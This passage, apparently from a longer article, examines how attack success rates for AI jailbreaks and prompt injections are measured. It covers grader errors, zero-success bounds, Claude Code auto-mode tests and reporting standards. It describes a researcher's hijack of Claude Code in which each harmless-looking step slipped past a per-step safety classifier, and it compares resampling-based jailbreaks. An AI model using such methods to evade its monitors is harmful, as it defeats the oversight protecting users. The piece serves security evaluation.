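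In biology the grader missed 33% of successes. If it missed that share for every technique, even a perfect one would score below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be that uniform, because ten techniques passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The check also deliberately included many unflagged outputs, so it may overstate the miss rate for the best techniques. Still, the counts of universal techniques are probably too low, and finding none in biology for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

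Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target model's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Such attacks were far more successful than fixed disguises in the tests of Fable 5 described earlier. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how well the two strongest models would resist an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### No successes in 720 runs

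Anthropic commissioned another test of Claude Code from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

If the 720 runs on each model were independent, seeing no successes would put the attack success rate below 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack. If every scenario either always works or never does, nine of those runs add no information, and counting each scenario once raises the bound to about 4%.

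The repeats are useful if some scenarios work only part of the time. If a scenario works one time in ten, ten runs would have a 65% chance of revealing it, compared with 10% for a single run. If all the vulnerable scenarios were of this kind, up to 6.3% of scenarios could be vulnerable, and at that limit about 0.6% of runs would succeed.

Even at the lower bound of 0.4%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time.

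The test also provides little information about auto mode. With the safeguard off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 runs, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The rate may have been low partly because Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex had a success rate of 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with its own automatic review.

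Apollo Research, which also studies AI safety, ran a separate, harder test of the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those previously missed. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these miss rates don't apply to ordinary use.

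Neither bound covers a new kind of attack. On August 26, 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger tested three variants five times each, and that they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main variant worked in three of five runs. Five runs is a very small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 15%, is well above the 4% bound.

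The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured the average success of a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one attack that would work and then repeated it. Each step of Rehberger's attack looked harmless, so a classifier that checked the steps one at a time was unlikely to block any of them. In the formula pm, m was close to 1, so the success rate depended mostly on how the target model behaved.

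Rehberger says Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was not a security guarantee. Anthropic also says on its own page that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Rehberger recommends restricting the agent's network access and isolating it from the rest of the computer. Unlike a classifier, these measures limit the damage even when an attack succeeds.

### When two success rates can be compared

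*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its intended quantity (measurement validity).

The paper's main example of the first problem is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. The first attack drew 392 outputs per request and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest, while GCG drew only one. If each output has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 392 outputs have a 98% chance of including at least one unsafe output. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better.

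Chouldechova and colleagues also drew 50 high-temperature outputs from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for each unaltered request. At least one output was unsafe for 83% of requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had reported an 88% success rate for the best one on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The graders were not identical, but the result suggests that a new attack should have to beat plain resampling with the same number of outputs.

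A benchmark can fail the second condition if its requests aren't harmful. In one set of ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

Grader errors can also differ between target models. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 50%. If the grader's recall and false positive rate are 76% and 16% on the first model's outputs but 90% and 30% on the second's, the reported rates will be 46% and 60%. The grader is 80% accurate on both, so reporting its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference.

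Repeated attempts enlarge small differences in a grader's false positive rate. If two models never produce an unsafe output, but the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of one model's outputs and 0.5% of the other's, the models would appear to have attack success rates of about 10% and 39% after 100 attempts per request.

The comparison of Claude Code and Codex meets the first condition fairly well. The test ran both products on the same scenarios, the same number of times, and with the same browser connection. But it compared them under particular settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. It also left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser extension.

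### What a published figure should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what they are measuring, check that their requests are really harmful, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each target model and attack. For results from repeated attempts, a reader also needs to know the following:

- The number of attempts per request, and whether one success is enough or every attempt has to succeed.
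- What changes between attempts, such as the prompt, the random seed or nothing at all. For large N, the share of distinct outputs helps to expose accidental copies.
- The number of separate requests or scenarios, as well as the total number of runs, and how the tester chose them.
- Whether the attack adapts to the target model's replies, and which model the attacker used to develop it.
- The exact model version, temperature, reasoning setting and safeguards. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.
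- Whether the test included the account limits that a real attacker would face.
- The uncertainty, including an upper bound when no attempt succeeds.
- The number of successes and attempts for each request. With these counts, other researchers can calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts, which matters because the ranking of two attacks or models can reverse as N grows.
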